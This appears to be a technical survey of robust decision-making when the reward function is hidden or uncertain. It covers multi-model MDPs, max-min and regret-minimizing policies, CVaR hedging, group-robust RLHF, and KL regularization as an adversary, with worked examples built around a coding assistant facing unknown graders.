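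The 2022 paper also covers any number M of reward functions. The agent then has to measure correlations among as many as 2M − 1 scores at once, or as many as the episode contains if that is fewer. The upper bound on the number of episodes grows like n raised to that number, so with three reward functions the exponent can reach 5. On some problems, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to √M. If each reward function always gives the same score to the same action, the exponent need only grow like log M. These bounds describe the hardest problems. In a very long episode, the agent might identify the active function as it goes along.

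### When the hidden variable also changes the transitions

A hidden variable may affect how the world responds as well as how the grader scores, a setup researchers call a multi-model decision process. The agent can then get clues about the variable from the states it observes, even if it never sees a reward. *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, by Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, applies this setup to preventive treatment for blood pressure and cholesterol, where published models of cardiovascular risk conflict.

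Suppose the coding assistant first sends either a draft or a written plan. A user who will run the tests replies only to a draft, and a user who will read the code replies only to a plan. The two kinds of user are equally likely. If the user gets the wrong message, they leave and the score is 0. If the user replies, the assistant gives answer A, B or C. Sending a draft and then A earns 0.5 on average, as does sending a plan and then B. Ending with C earns 0.35 on average, whichever message came first.

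A reply to a draft can only come from a user who runs the tests, so the original weights no longer apply after one. An assistant that averaged both the rewards and the transitions would miss this. It would expect a reply half the time whatever it sent, and after a reply it would give C, because C has the highest blended score.

In an ordinary decision process, the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, which is why we can solve the Bellman equation backward from the end. Here the best answer depends on the first message, because that message determines what a reply reveals, and the best first message depends on the answer that will follow. In a large problem, many choices can depend on one another like this.

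*Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) uses this interdependence to prove that finding the best policy that ignores history is NP-hard. The proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is an NP-complete problem. Each clause becomes a possible model. The agent visits the clause's three variables in turn, chooses true or false for each, and earns 1 as soon as a choice satisfies the clause. It can see the variable but not the clause. A policy that ignores history can earn an average of 1 only when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. Even guaranteeing a fixed fraction above 7/8 of the best return is NP-hard. Flipping a coin for each variable achieves 7/8, since a clause fails only if all three flips fail to satisfy it.

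That proof uses many models, but two are enough to make the problem hard. According to Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021), averaging over models is NP-hard both for tasks of fixed length and for tasks that never end. When the models share transitions, a policy produces one set of state-action frequencies, and the agent can optimize over those directly. When two models have different transitions, the policy produces two sets of frequencies, and the agent cannot adjust one without affecting the other.

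*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) proves that a related problem is hard with just two models. In this problem, the agent ignores history and tries to minimize the larger of its expected costs under the two models. The proof takes a list of whole numbers, and each of the agent's choices determines which model's cost increases by the next number. The larger total can be as low as half the sum of the list only if the list splits into two groups with equal totals, and deciding whether it does is NP-complete. Random choices could balance the expected totals without such a split, so the proof adds a second choice at each step that raises the expected cost if the agent randomizes.

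Practical algorithms do not guarantee an optimal policy. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (Su and Petrik, 2024) presents one called CADP, which searches for a policy that depends only on the current state and step number. It starts from any such policy and works forward to calculate the probability of each combination of model and state at each step. Then it works backward and picks, in each state, the action with the highest average value across models, weighted by those probabilities. It repeats both passes until the return stops rising. The return never falls between rounds, but the final policy may be only a local optimum, which no change in a single state can improve.

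If the reader's scores count double, the draft-or-plan example shows how CADP can improve a policy and how it can get stuck. An older method, WSU, also works backward but uses the original odds in every state. After a reply, it chooses C because C's blended score is 1.05 and B's is 1. It therefore sends a plan first and earns 0.7. Starting from that policy, CADP takes into account that only readers reply to plans, switches to B and earns 1. But if CADP starts from a draft followed by A, which earns 0.5, it stays there, because changing only the message earns 0 and changing only the answer earns at most 0.35.

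Su and Petrik prove that on some problems, every policy that ignores history earns less reward than the best history-using policy, by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the task. But history is hard to exploit in practice. On their five benchmark problems, two solvers that use history failed to finish within 15 hours on three problems and did worse than CADP on the other two. A third history-using method beat CADP only on an inventory problem, by 327 to 323.

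CADP's advantage over WSU also varied by problem. On a small pest-control problem, its average return was −1,067, compared with −1,915 for WSU, −2,147 for averaging the rewards and transitions, and −882 for an agent told the true model. On the river-swimming, inventory and HIV-treatment problems, CADP and WSU were practically tied.

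## With unknown odds: the worst-case policy and the blend behind it

An assistant that doesn't know how often each grader is active has no weights for averaging their scores. It can instead judge each policy by its lowest return across the possible reward functions r1, …, rN, and choose the policy whose lowest return is highest:

max over π of minᵢ R(π, rᵢ)

The worst-case policy solves this max-min problem. In the coding example, that policy is answer C. Answer A alone guarantees nothing, because the reader may be grading, and B alone also guarantees nothing. An even mixture of A and B guarantees 0.5, while C guarantees 0.7.

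A smaller example shows more of the structure. Suppose C is not available and the reader gives B only half a point.

| Answer | Grader T (tests) | Grader R (reader) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 |

If the assistant gives A with probability p, its expected return is p under T and 0.5(1 − p) under R. The return under T rises with p and the return under R falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/3. The worst-case policy therefore gives A with probability 1/3 and guarantees an expected return of 1/3, whereas always giving the same answer guarantees only 0.

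Randomizing never raised the average return when the odds were known, but it is essential when they are unknown. It works only if the choice of grader doesn't depend on the answer. A manager who reads each answer first could send every A to the reader and every B to the tests, and the assistant would earn nothing however it randomized.

### The case for and against judging by the worst case

The classic defense of the worst-case policy comes from economics. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. No single probability explains this, because anyone who thinks red is less likely than one half in the second urn should prefer that urn when betting on black. *Maxmin expected utility* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives axioms for a decision maker who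 holds a set of probability distributions and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the set contains every proportion of red balls from 40% to 60%, a bet on either color in the second urn has a lowest chance of winning of 40%, compared with 50% in the first.

The max-min problem over graders is the extreme case, in which the set contains all possible odds. A weighted average of returns can't be lower than the smallest return, and it equals the smallest return when that return gets all the weight. The lowest average across all odds is therefore the lowest return under a single grader.

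*Rationality of Belief* argues that people often have too little information to form a single probability distribution, which supports using a set. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, choosing one option over another is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The choice is subjectively rational if the option's lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the other option's lowest. In the two-answer example, the objective standard can't rank A against B, because each is better under one grader. The subjective standard ranks every pair of policies and puts the one-in-three mixture at the top.

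The main objection is that the rule ignores whatever the agent knows about the odds. Suppose the company's records show that T grades 99% of answers. The worst-case policy still gives A one time in three and earns 1/3 on average, while always giving A would earn 0.99. Shrinking the set of odds reduces this loss, but someone has to justify the smaller set.

The result also depends heavily on which reward functions are on the list. If we add a third grader that gives A nothing and B only 0.1, the worst-case policy chooses A one time in eleven, and the guarantee falls from 1/3 to 1/11. This happens even if the third grader almost never grades anything, because the worst-case calculation doesn't use its odds.

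A less obvious weakness is that the worst-case policy depends on how generously the reader scores. If she adds half a point to every score under R, her preferences stay the same, and so does the best policy for any blended reward. But a policy that gives A with probability p now returns p under T and 1 − 0.5p under R. These are equal at p = 2/3, so the worst-case policy gives A twice as often as before.

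### The linear program

For a finite list of reward functions, a computer can find the worst-case policy with a linear program, a standard type of problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear. Grand-Clément obtains it by choosing the state-action frequencies μ(s, a) instead of the policy itself, with one extra variable t for the guarantee. Written out in full, the program is to maximize t subject to

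t ≤ Σ μ(s, a)·rᵢ(s, a), for every reward function i

Σₐ μ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′)·μ(s′, a′), for every state s

μ(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state-action pair

The first line keeps t at or below the return under each reward function, so the largest possible t is the best guarantee. The second line ensures that some policy can produce these frequencies. It requires the discounted time spent in s to equal the chance p₀(s) of starting there plus the discounted flow into s from all state-action pairs (s′, a′). Dividing μ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s gives the policy's probability of taking a there.

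In the two-answer example, the program reduces to maximizing t subject to t ≤ pA, t ≤ 0.5pB and pA + pB = 1. In a larger problem, each additional reward function adds only one constraint.

The program needs to consider only stationary policies, which ignore history, because they can produce every achievable set of frequencies. However, the policy it finds may have to randomize.

### Why uncertain rewards are easier than uncertain transitions

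A worst-case policy can't be worked out one state at a time, because the right action in one situation may depend on what happens in others, as this variant of an example from Grand-Clément shows. Half of all requests are for quick scripts, and the only sensible answer scores 1 with the tests and 0 with the reader. The other half are for tutorials, where the assistant can give a plain answer, which scores 0.5 with either grader, or a heavily annotated one, which scores 0 with the tests and 1 with the reader.

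If every request were for a tutorial, the worst-case policy would choose the plain answer, which guarantees 0.5. But if the same unknown grader scores both scripts and tutorials, plain tutorials give the assistant an average of 0.75 under the tests and only 0.25 under the reader, while annotated tutorials give it 0.5 under both. The scripts already score well under the tests, so the tutorials should make up for the scripts' low score under the reader.

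If one grader might score the scripts and the other the tutorials, the worst case is that the reader scores the scripts and the tests score the tutorials. Plain tutorials then guarantee 0.25 overall and annotated ones guarantee 0, so the plain answer is best again. Researchers call this kind of uncertainty rectangular, meaning that the worst case in each state is independent of the worst case in every other. Rectangularity allows a modified Bellman equation to solve the problem, but it also makes the policy more cautious, because the policy has to guard against combinations that may never occur.

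When transitions are uncertain, researchers usually accept this extra caution because the alternative is hard to compute. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) lists the problem as NP-hard for general non-rectangular convex sets. When only the rewards are uncertain, each policy's frequencies are the same under every reward function, so the linear program can compare all the reward functions without assuming that they vary independently across states.

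Uncertainty about both is harder still. Grand-Clément proves that even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard when the reward also depends on the next state, including for rectangular sets.

### The least favorable odds

Although the max-min problem contains no odds, its solution comes with some. Imagine that an opponent sets the odds to make the task as unrewarding as possible, and that the agent learns the odds, though not the active grader, before choosing its policy. The opponent picks the least favorable odds, under which even the best policy earns least. The agent then earns exactly as much as the worst-case policy guarantees:

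max over π of minᵢ R(π, rᵢ) = min over w of max over π of R(π, w1·r1 + … + wN·rN)

In the two-answer example, let w be the odds of T. Answer A earns w on average and B earns 0.5(1 − w). The higher of these two averages is smallest when they are equal, at w = 1/3, where both are 1/3. Giving A one time in three guarantees the same average. The odds of T and the share of A are both 1/3 only because the table of scores is symmetric. With the original three answers, all odds of T from 0.3 to 0.7 are least favorable, since C is the best answer throughout that range and earns 0.7.

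One half of the proof shows that the right side of the equation is at least v, the return that the worst-case policy guarantees. Under any odds, this policy earns an average of returns that are all at least v, so the average is also at least v. The best policy for those odds earns at least as much.

For the other half, list each policy's returns under the N reward functions as a point in N-dimensional space. Returns are linear in the state-action frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a polytope, so these points form a polytope too. Call it K. No point in K has every coordinate above v, since the corresponding policy would then guarantee more than v. So K doesn't overlap with the region Q where every coordinate exceeds v. Both sets are convex, which means that a flat surface separates them. In other words, there are numbers w1, …, wN, not all zero, such that

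Σ wᵢxᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢyᵢ for every x in K and every y in Q

None of these numbers can be negative. If wᵢ were negative, raising yᵢ without limit would keep y in Q but push the right side below the left. Dividing the numbers by their sum turns them into odds. Let y approach the corner of Q, where every coordinate equals v. The inequality becomes Σ wᵢxᵢ ≤ v, so no policy earns more than v on average under these odds, which completes the proof.

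Grand-Clément proves the result for convex sets of reward functions, using a general theorem about when the order of a maximum and a minimum can be swapped. A finite list is not convex, so the opponent must be able to choose odds over the graders, not just a single grader. If the opponent had to name one grader in the two-answer example, the assistant would earn 1 or 0.5, both more than 1/3.

### What the blend leaves open

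Under the least favorable odds, the worst-case policy earns at least v and no policy earns more than v, so the worst-case policy is optimal for the blended reward with those odds as weights. An agent that refuses to assign odds and follows this policy therefore acts optimally for a particular set of odds.

But the blended reward may not be enough to identify the worst-case policy. At odds of 1/3 in the two-answer example, A, B and every mixture of them earn 1/3. A program that maximized this blended reward could therefore return "always A", which earns nothing if the reader is grading. Changing the weights doesn't help, because only A is optimal if the weight on T is slightly above 1/3, and only B is if it is slightly below. No blended reward in this example has the one-in-three mixture as its only optimal policy, but adding a penalty for moving away from a reference policy can break such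 ties.

Whenever the worst-case policy has to randomize, at least one other policy ties with it under the blend, because for any known odds some optimal policy never randomizes. In the three-answer example, the worst-case policy doesn't have to randomize. C alone is optimal for the blended reward at any odds strictly between 0.3 and 0.7, so maximizing that reward at those odds finds the worst-case policy.

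The least favorable odds also show which graders limit the guarantee. The worst-case policy earns at least v under every grader, and its average return under these odds is exactly v. It must therefore earn exactly v under every grader to which the odds give positive weight.

When the least favorable weights give a reward function zero weight, a worst-case policy can score lower on that function than it needs to. Suppose the assistant has two answers that both score 0.5 with the reader, but one passes all the tests and the other passes half. Each guarantees 0.5, so each is a worst-case policy, and all the least favorable weight falls on the reader. But the second answer is not Pareto-optimal, because switching to the first raises the test score without lowering the reader's score. Grand-Clément proves that at least one worst-case policy is Pareto-optimal if the set of achievable returns is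 closed and bounded, as it is here. One way to find such a policy is to solve for the guarantee, then choose the policy with the highest total return across the reward functions among those that achieve it.

### Minimizing regret instead

The worst-case policy in the two-answer example gives B most of the time, even though B never scores more than 0.5. The rule concentrates on the reader because her scores are low, regardless of how much the assistant could gain from her. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call such policies conservative and propose minimizing the largest regret instead. A policy's regret under a reward function is the best return possible under that function minus the policy's own return. They note that the statistician Leonard Savage, who originated the idea, suggested it without endorsing it.

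In the example, giving A with probability p has a regret of 1 − p under T and 0.5p under R. These are equal at p = 2/3, so the policy that minimizes the largest regret gives A two-thirds of the time.

| Share of A | Return under T | Return under R | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

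Whichever grader is active, the worst-case policy gets a return of at least 1/3, and the regret policy gets a return within 1/3 of the best any policy could achieve with that grader.

A grader's generosity doesn't affect regret, because adding half a point to all the reader's scores also raises the best possible return under her by half a point. Minimizing the largest regret is the same as solving the max-min problem after shifting each grader's scores so that the best possible return under that grader is 0. That is why the worst-case policy for the more generous reader also gave A two times in three.

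But regret also has a weakness, because an option nobody should choose can affect the decision. Suppose the assistant gains a third answer that the reader scores at 1 but that damages the project, so the tests score it at −5. The best possible return under R rises from 0.5 to 1. The regret policy still never gives the new answer, but it now gives A one time in three instead of two times in three, while the worst-case policy doesn't change.

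The choice of criterion can also matter when the agent can't randomize. In the original example, always giving A and always giving B both guarantee 0, so the worst-case rule ranks them equally. The regret rule favors A, whose largest regret is 0.5, compared with 1 for B. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines regret the same way for a finite list of decision processes that may differ in transitions and starting states as well as rewards.

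The regret policy is easy to compute when there is a finite list of reward functions with common transitions. We find the best return under each reward function, subtract it on the right side of the corresponding constraint, and solve the same linear program. The computation is harder when only a range is known for each reward. The worst reward function for a given policy then has every reward at one end of its range, so 50 uncertain rewards give 2⁵⁰ candidates, or about a quadrillion. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, cite an earlier proof that finding the regret policy in this case is NP-hard. The max-min problem over the same ranges is still a linear program.

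Regan and Boutilier find the best policy against a small collection of reward functions instead of listing all the corners. They then search for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret. If this regret is larger than the policy's largest regret within the collection, they add the new function and repeat.

Oh and Kim instead find all the policies that could be optimal. Each such policy is best in one region of the space of reward functions, and their algorithm moves from region to region until it has visited them all. The three ranges of odds in the three-answer example are one-dimensional regions of this kind. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the number of these policies and was orders of magnitude faster than the previous method for finding them.

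Regan and Boutilier used regret to decide which questions to ask a user whose reward function is only partly known. Each question asks whether the reward for one state-action pair is at least some number. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, their method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. In a problem about allocating computing resources, it asked about 12% of the rewards, while a similar method based on the worst-case policy asked about 68%. The regret-based policies also came much closer to the true optimum. Part of this advantage came from asking more informative questions, so the results don't show how the two kinds of policy would compare given the same information.

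### Training language models for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the max-min problem to language models trained on human preferences. The method divides annotators into groups and fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. If group membership is unknown, an algorithm alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting the models. Training then repeatedly finds the group whose average reward is lowest under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

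The two-answer example shows how this procedure produces a blend. Training raises the share of A when it is below 1/3, because T then gives the lower return, and lowers the share when it is above 1/3. With plain gradient steps, a step for T moves the policy twice as far as a step for R, because T's two scores differ by 1 and R's by 0.5. The share can therefore stay near 1/3 only if about one step in three is for T, which matches the least favorable odds. An algorithm that rescales the rewards at each step would need a different proportion.

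Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method with GPT-2 on movie reviews. In the preference data, 80% of the comparisons favored positive text and 20% favored short text. Training on a single reward model made the text positive but too long, while the max-min method made it positive and short.

They then used a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. Across three pairs of groups with conflicting preferences, the max-min model's answers beat the original model's 56% to 60% of the time by the minority's standards. A model trained on a single reward, with ten majority annotators for each minority one, won only 45% to 46% of the time. By the majority's standards, the two methods had about the same win rates.

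That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the max-min reward models were trained on data split evenly between the groups. Compared with a single reward model also trained on evenly split data, the minority's win rate rose by only 2, 3 and 8 percentage points. Each evaluation used 50 prompts, so a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. There is stronger evidence that a single reward model neglects a small group. Its accuracy at predicting the minority's choices fell from 70% when the groups were equal to 42% when the majority was ten times larger, which is worse than guessing.

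*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tests the max-min method when the worst-off group is also rare. The method doesn't need the odds that each group is active, but it does need an accurate reward model for each group, and a rare group supplies few comparisons to train one on. The paper's alternative trains one layer of the reward model on everybody's comparisons and gives each group its own way of combining that layer's outputs. If the groups share some preferences, the minority's reward model can learn those from the majority's data.

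The experiments tested this on movie reviews and grade-school math problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted short text, and the minority wanted mainly positive text that was also short. For the math problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The table shows the average score by the minority's standards.

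| Minority share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared layer | Math, max-min | Math, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on math, well above every entry in the table, so most of what the minority lost was due to inaccurate reward models rather than the max-min goal. Sharing a layer helped on reviews at every minority share, but on math it helped only up to 10% and slightly hurt above that. The max-min scores on math also vary erratically, with a lower score at 5% than at 1%. Differences between training runs may explain some of the gaps.

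Another problem with these methods is that the comparisons can't determine which group is worst off, however much data is collected. Both papers use the standard model of pairwise preferences, which predicts an annotator's choice from the difference between the rewards of two answers. Adding a constant to one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it can change which group has the lowest average reward. Somebody therefore has to fix a zero point for each group, for example by setting the original model's average reward to 0 for every group.

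Other methods apply the same idea directly to the training loss, without reward models. *TPO* (2026) describes this family as minimizing the worst expected loss over all possible mixtures of the groups, and includes MaxMin-RLHF in it. These methods can keep a running weight for every group instead of training only on the worst-off group at each step. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a paper on answering questions about financial regulation, summarizes one version, Group Robust Preference Optimization, which alternates between updating the model on the weighted loss and shifting weight toward groups with high losses. It also adjusts for group size so that small groups aren't at a disadvantage.

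Using the loss settles the zero point, but it favors groups whose members often contradict each other. No model can predict such a group's choices well, so its loss stays high, and the weights keep moving toward it even when the model can do little to reduce that loss. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss for each group would correct this, much as regret corrects for a harsh grader, but it requires estimating that lowest loss.

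Gains for the worst-off group are also hard to measure, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low. If two groups both have a true score of 0.70 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the lower measurement averages about 0.67. When the best of many candidates is picked, its score tends to be too high, since noise probably raised it.

*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examines both effects in prompt optimization, which searches for better instructions without changing the model's parameters. On a dataset of online comments, the gain for the worst-off group was no larger than chance could produce. On a multilingual test of toxicity detection, performance on Amharic improved, but the worst-group score didn't reflect this because a different group became the lowest. None of the four gains for specific groups carried over to either of two other models.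 The paper recommends reporting the gain for the group that was worst off at the start, along with the gain that selection alone would produce.

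## Hedging between the average and the worst case

Several criteria fall between maximizing the average return, which ignores how badly the agent might do under an unlikely grader, and maximizing the worst case, which ignores how likely each grader is. In the two-answer example, A earns 1 from the tests and B earns 0.5 from the reader. Suppose the assistant believes the tests are active with probability 0.8. Always giving A then has the highest average return, 0.8, but earns nothing if the reader is grading. The mixture that maximizes the worst case gives A one time in three and earns 1/3 under either grader.

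### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share δ of a distribution, such as the worst 5%. Here, that share consists of the reward functions under which the policy's return is lowest, taken in order until their probabilities add up to δ. If the last one would push the total past δ, only the part of its probability needed to reach δ counts. With δ = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and for very small δ it is the lowest return.

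Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply CVaR to an agent that infers its reward function from demonstrations. A few demonstrations usually fit many reward functions, so the agent ends up with a probability for each. It then maximizes

λ · (average return) + (1 − λ) · CVaR

where λ is between 0 and 1. The returns in this formula are already averages over the randomness within an episode, so the criterion penalizes only uncertainty about the reward function.

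In the two-answer example, take λ = 0 and δ = 0.5. For "always A", the worst half of the probability is the reader's 0.2, with reward 0, plus 0.3 from the tests, with reward 1. The CVaR is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, above the 1/3 that the mixture earns, so the agent always gives A. At δ = 0.2, the worst part is all from the reader, so "always A" has a CVaR of 0 and the mixture wins. The two policies tie at δ = 0.3, where the worst part is two-thirds reader and one-third tests, which are the least favorable odds from the pure worst-case problem.

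Unlike the pure worst case, CVaR depends on how rare a grader is. If the tests were active 99% of the time, the agent would always give A unless δ was below 1.5%.

A gradual change in the weight λ can change the best policy abruptly. At δ = 0.2, "always A" scores 0.8λ and the mixture scores 1/3, so the best policy switches from the mixture to "always A" as λ rises past about 0.42. With many possible reward functions, there are more jumps, and they are smaller.

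To compute the best policy, Brown and colleagues use an equivalent formula for CVaR:

max over σ of σ − (1/δ) · Σ wᵢ · max(0, σ − R(π, rᵢ))

The best σ is the return that separates the worst part of the distribution from the rest. The formula can be included in the linear program for the worst-case policy by adding σ as a variable. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

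One example concerns aging machines. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is cheap on average but might be very expensive, especially for old machines. The example uses 2,000 sampled reward functions and sets δ to 1%. The policy with the best average never replaced anything. The policy with the best CVaR sometimes replaced parts in the second and third of four stages of aging, and always did in the fourth. Policies between these two had a slightly lower average return than the first, but a much better return in the worst 1%.

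### Hedging with policy gradients

The linear program requires known transitions and a manageable number of states. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, adapted the criterion to policy-gradient training. At each step, their algorithm estimates the current policy's return under every reward function, finds the ones in the worst part, and gives each reward function the weight

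wᵢ · (λ + (1 − λ)/δ) if it is in the worst part, and wᵢ · λ otherwise

The update is then an ordinary policy-gradient step on the reward blended with these weights. With λ = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, a reward function's weight is six times larger when it is in the worst part than when it is not. The weights change during training because the worst part depends on the current policy.

In one test, a simulated robot could take a shortcut through a gray region. Crossing it gave an average reward of +5 but had a 5% chance of giving −500. The robot went straight through when λ was high and almost entirely avoided the region when λ was low. But the policy trained at λ = 0 had a worse average return and a worse CVaR than the one trained at λ = 0.2. Javed and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable because a reward function's weight changes abruptly when the function enters or leaves the worst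 part.

Hedging can also help when the average reward function is misleading. In another test, a robot had to infer from three comparisons between demonstrations that it should collect trash and stay out of a gray border area. The average of the plausible reward functions rewarded staying in the white area about as much as collecting trash, and a robot trained on it picked up 1.6 pieces per episode. The hedging robot picked up 8.4, because many plausible reward functions penalized staying in the white area, and idling there would have scored poorly under them. The best of the other methods picked up 3.4. Javed and colleagues reported the hedging method's results at its best value of λ, which favors it somewhat, but the gap is large.

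### A smoother criterion

Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, study a criterion that changes the policy gradually. They consider an agent that doesn't know a parameter of its problem and can't observe its costs, which matches the hidden-reward setting. In terms of returns, the agent maximizes

−(1/η) · ln Σ wᵢ · exp(−η · R(π, rᵢ))

The number η measures risk aversion. When η is small, the criterion is roughly the average return minus η/2 times the variance of the return across reward functions. As η grows, the criterion approaches the lowest return. In the two-answer example, the best policy gives A with probability 1/3 + 1.39/η, or always gives A if that value exceeds 1.

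| Risk aversion η | Share of A | Average return | Return if the reader grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Unlimited | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

This criterion also amounts to a game against an opponent who can replace the true odds with less favorable ones, but faces a larger penalty the further it moves from them. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that the agent's best policy is also optimal for an agent that maximizes average reward under more pessimistic odds. They show that CVaR leads to the same kind of policy. Under CVaR, the opponent can raise the probability of any reward function by a factor of up to 1/δ without penalty.

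A hedging agent therefore maximizes some blended reward, but we may learn little from the blend about how cautious the agent is. In the last three rows of the table, the pessimistic odds are the least favorable ones, at which A and B tie, so all three policies maximize the same blended reward.

### Penalizing uncertain answers one at a time

A simpler method lowers each answer's score according to how uncertain it is, for example by subtracting the standard deviation of the graders' scores from their average. In the three-answer example at even odds, A and B each have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so they score 0. C scores 0.7 with both graders, so its score stays at 0.7. But because this method gives each answer a single number, randomizing never improves on the best single answer. In the two-answer example, the method therefore can't find the mixture that protects the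 agent against both graders.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind to choose among answers from a language model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. With a large N, the winner is often an unusual answer that the reward model overrates. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. They then subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from each score, since a large error should indicate an unfamiliar answer.

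On grade-school math problems, the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% accuracy but fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks unlike those used to train the second network, the reward model alone fell to 1.7% and the combination got 11.0%. Using the penalty alone, which means picking the most typical answer, did best at 22.1%. Yu and colleagues' penalty detects unfamiliar answers rather than disagreement among plausible graders.

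### An adversary who pays to change the reward

Reinforcement learning objectives often include a bonus for randomness or a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. People who train language models commonly use the penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. Several papers show that adding either one is equivalent to hedging against an adversary who changes the reward.

A policy's average reward plus its entropy equals its worst-case average reward against a particular adversary. Entropy, −Σ π(a) ln π(a), measures how evenly a policy π spreads its choices. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, imagine an adversary who picks any probability distribution q over the actions and adds −ln q(a) to the reward for each action a. On average this adds −Σ π(a) ln q(a), which is smallest when q equals π, and that minimum is the entropy.

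This adversary is odd, because −ln q(a) is never negative and so it can only add reward. In a later paper, Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, note that the resulting guarantee doesn't even cover the reward function used in training. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, fix this by measuring randomness relative to a reference policy π₀. For one decision, the agent maximizes

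Σ π(a)·r(a) − κ · Σ π(a) · ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same. The strength of the penalty is κ. If π₀ gives every action equal probability, this objective differs from the entropy version only by a constant.

Now let an adversary subtract an amount d(a) from the reward for each action, with a negative d(a) meaning an increase. The adversary pays

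κ · ( Σ π₀(a) · exp(d(a)/κ) − 1 )

It wants to minimize the agent's reward plus this payment. Setting the derivative with respect to d(a) to zero gives π(a) = π₀(a)·exp(d(a)/κ), and therefore

d(a) = κ · ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The adversary therefore lowers the reward for actions that the policy chooses more often than the reference policy does, and raises it for those it chooses less often. Substituting this d(a) into the payment gives zero because each policy's probabilities sum to 1. This leaves the agent's reward minus κ times the KL divergence, which is the penalized objective.

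In the two-answer example at the original odds, the blended rewards are 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B. With κ = 0.2 and an even reference policy, the best policy gives A 97% of the time. The adversary takes 0.13 from A and adds 0.57 to B, which makes both worth 0.67. At the optimum, the adversary's changes always leave the agent indifferent among all the actions it uses. In longer tasks, the same holds once the value of the next state is included.

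The result extends to other penalties. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) shows that for any convex penalty, the policy that is best with the penalty is also optimal without it for the reward function the adversary chooses. With a KL penalty, the actions tie under that reward function, so many other policies are optimal for it too. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) instead started with a set of possible rewards and derived the penalty that protects against it. Brekelmans and colleagues find that the same penalty protects against a larger set of rewards.

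### What this implies for ordinary training

The equivalence comes with a guarantee. The policy earns at least its penalized value under every changed reward function r − d for which

Σ π₀(a) · exp(d(a)/κ) ≤ 1

Training a model with a KL penalty does not necessarily hedge it against its hidden graders. In the example, replacing the blended reward with the reader's scores lowers A's reward by 0.8 and raises B's by 0.4, which makes the left side of the condition about 27, far above 1. The policy that gives A 97% of the time has a penalized value of 0.67 but earns only 0.015 from the reader.

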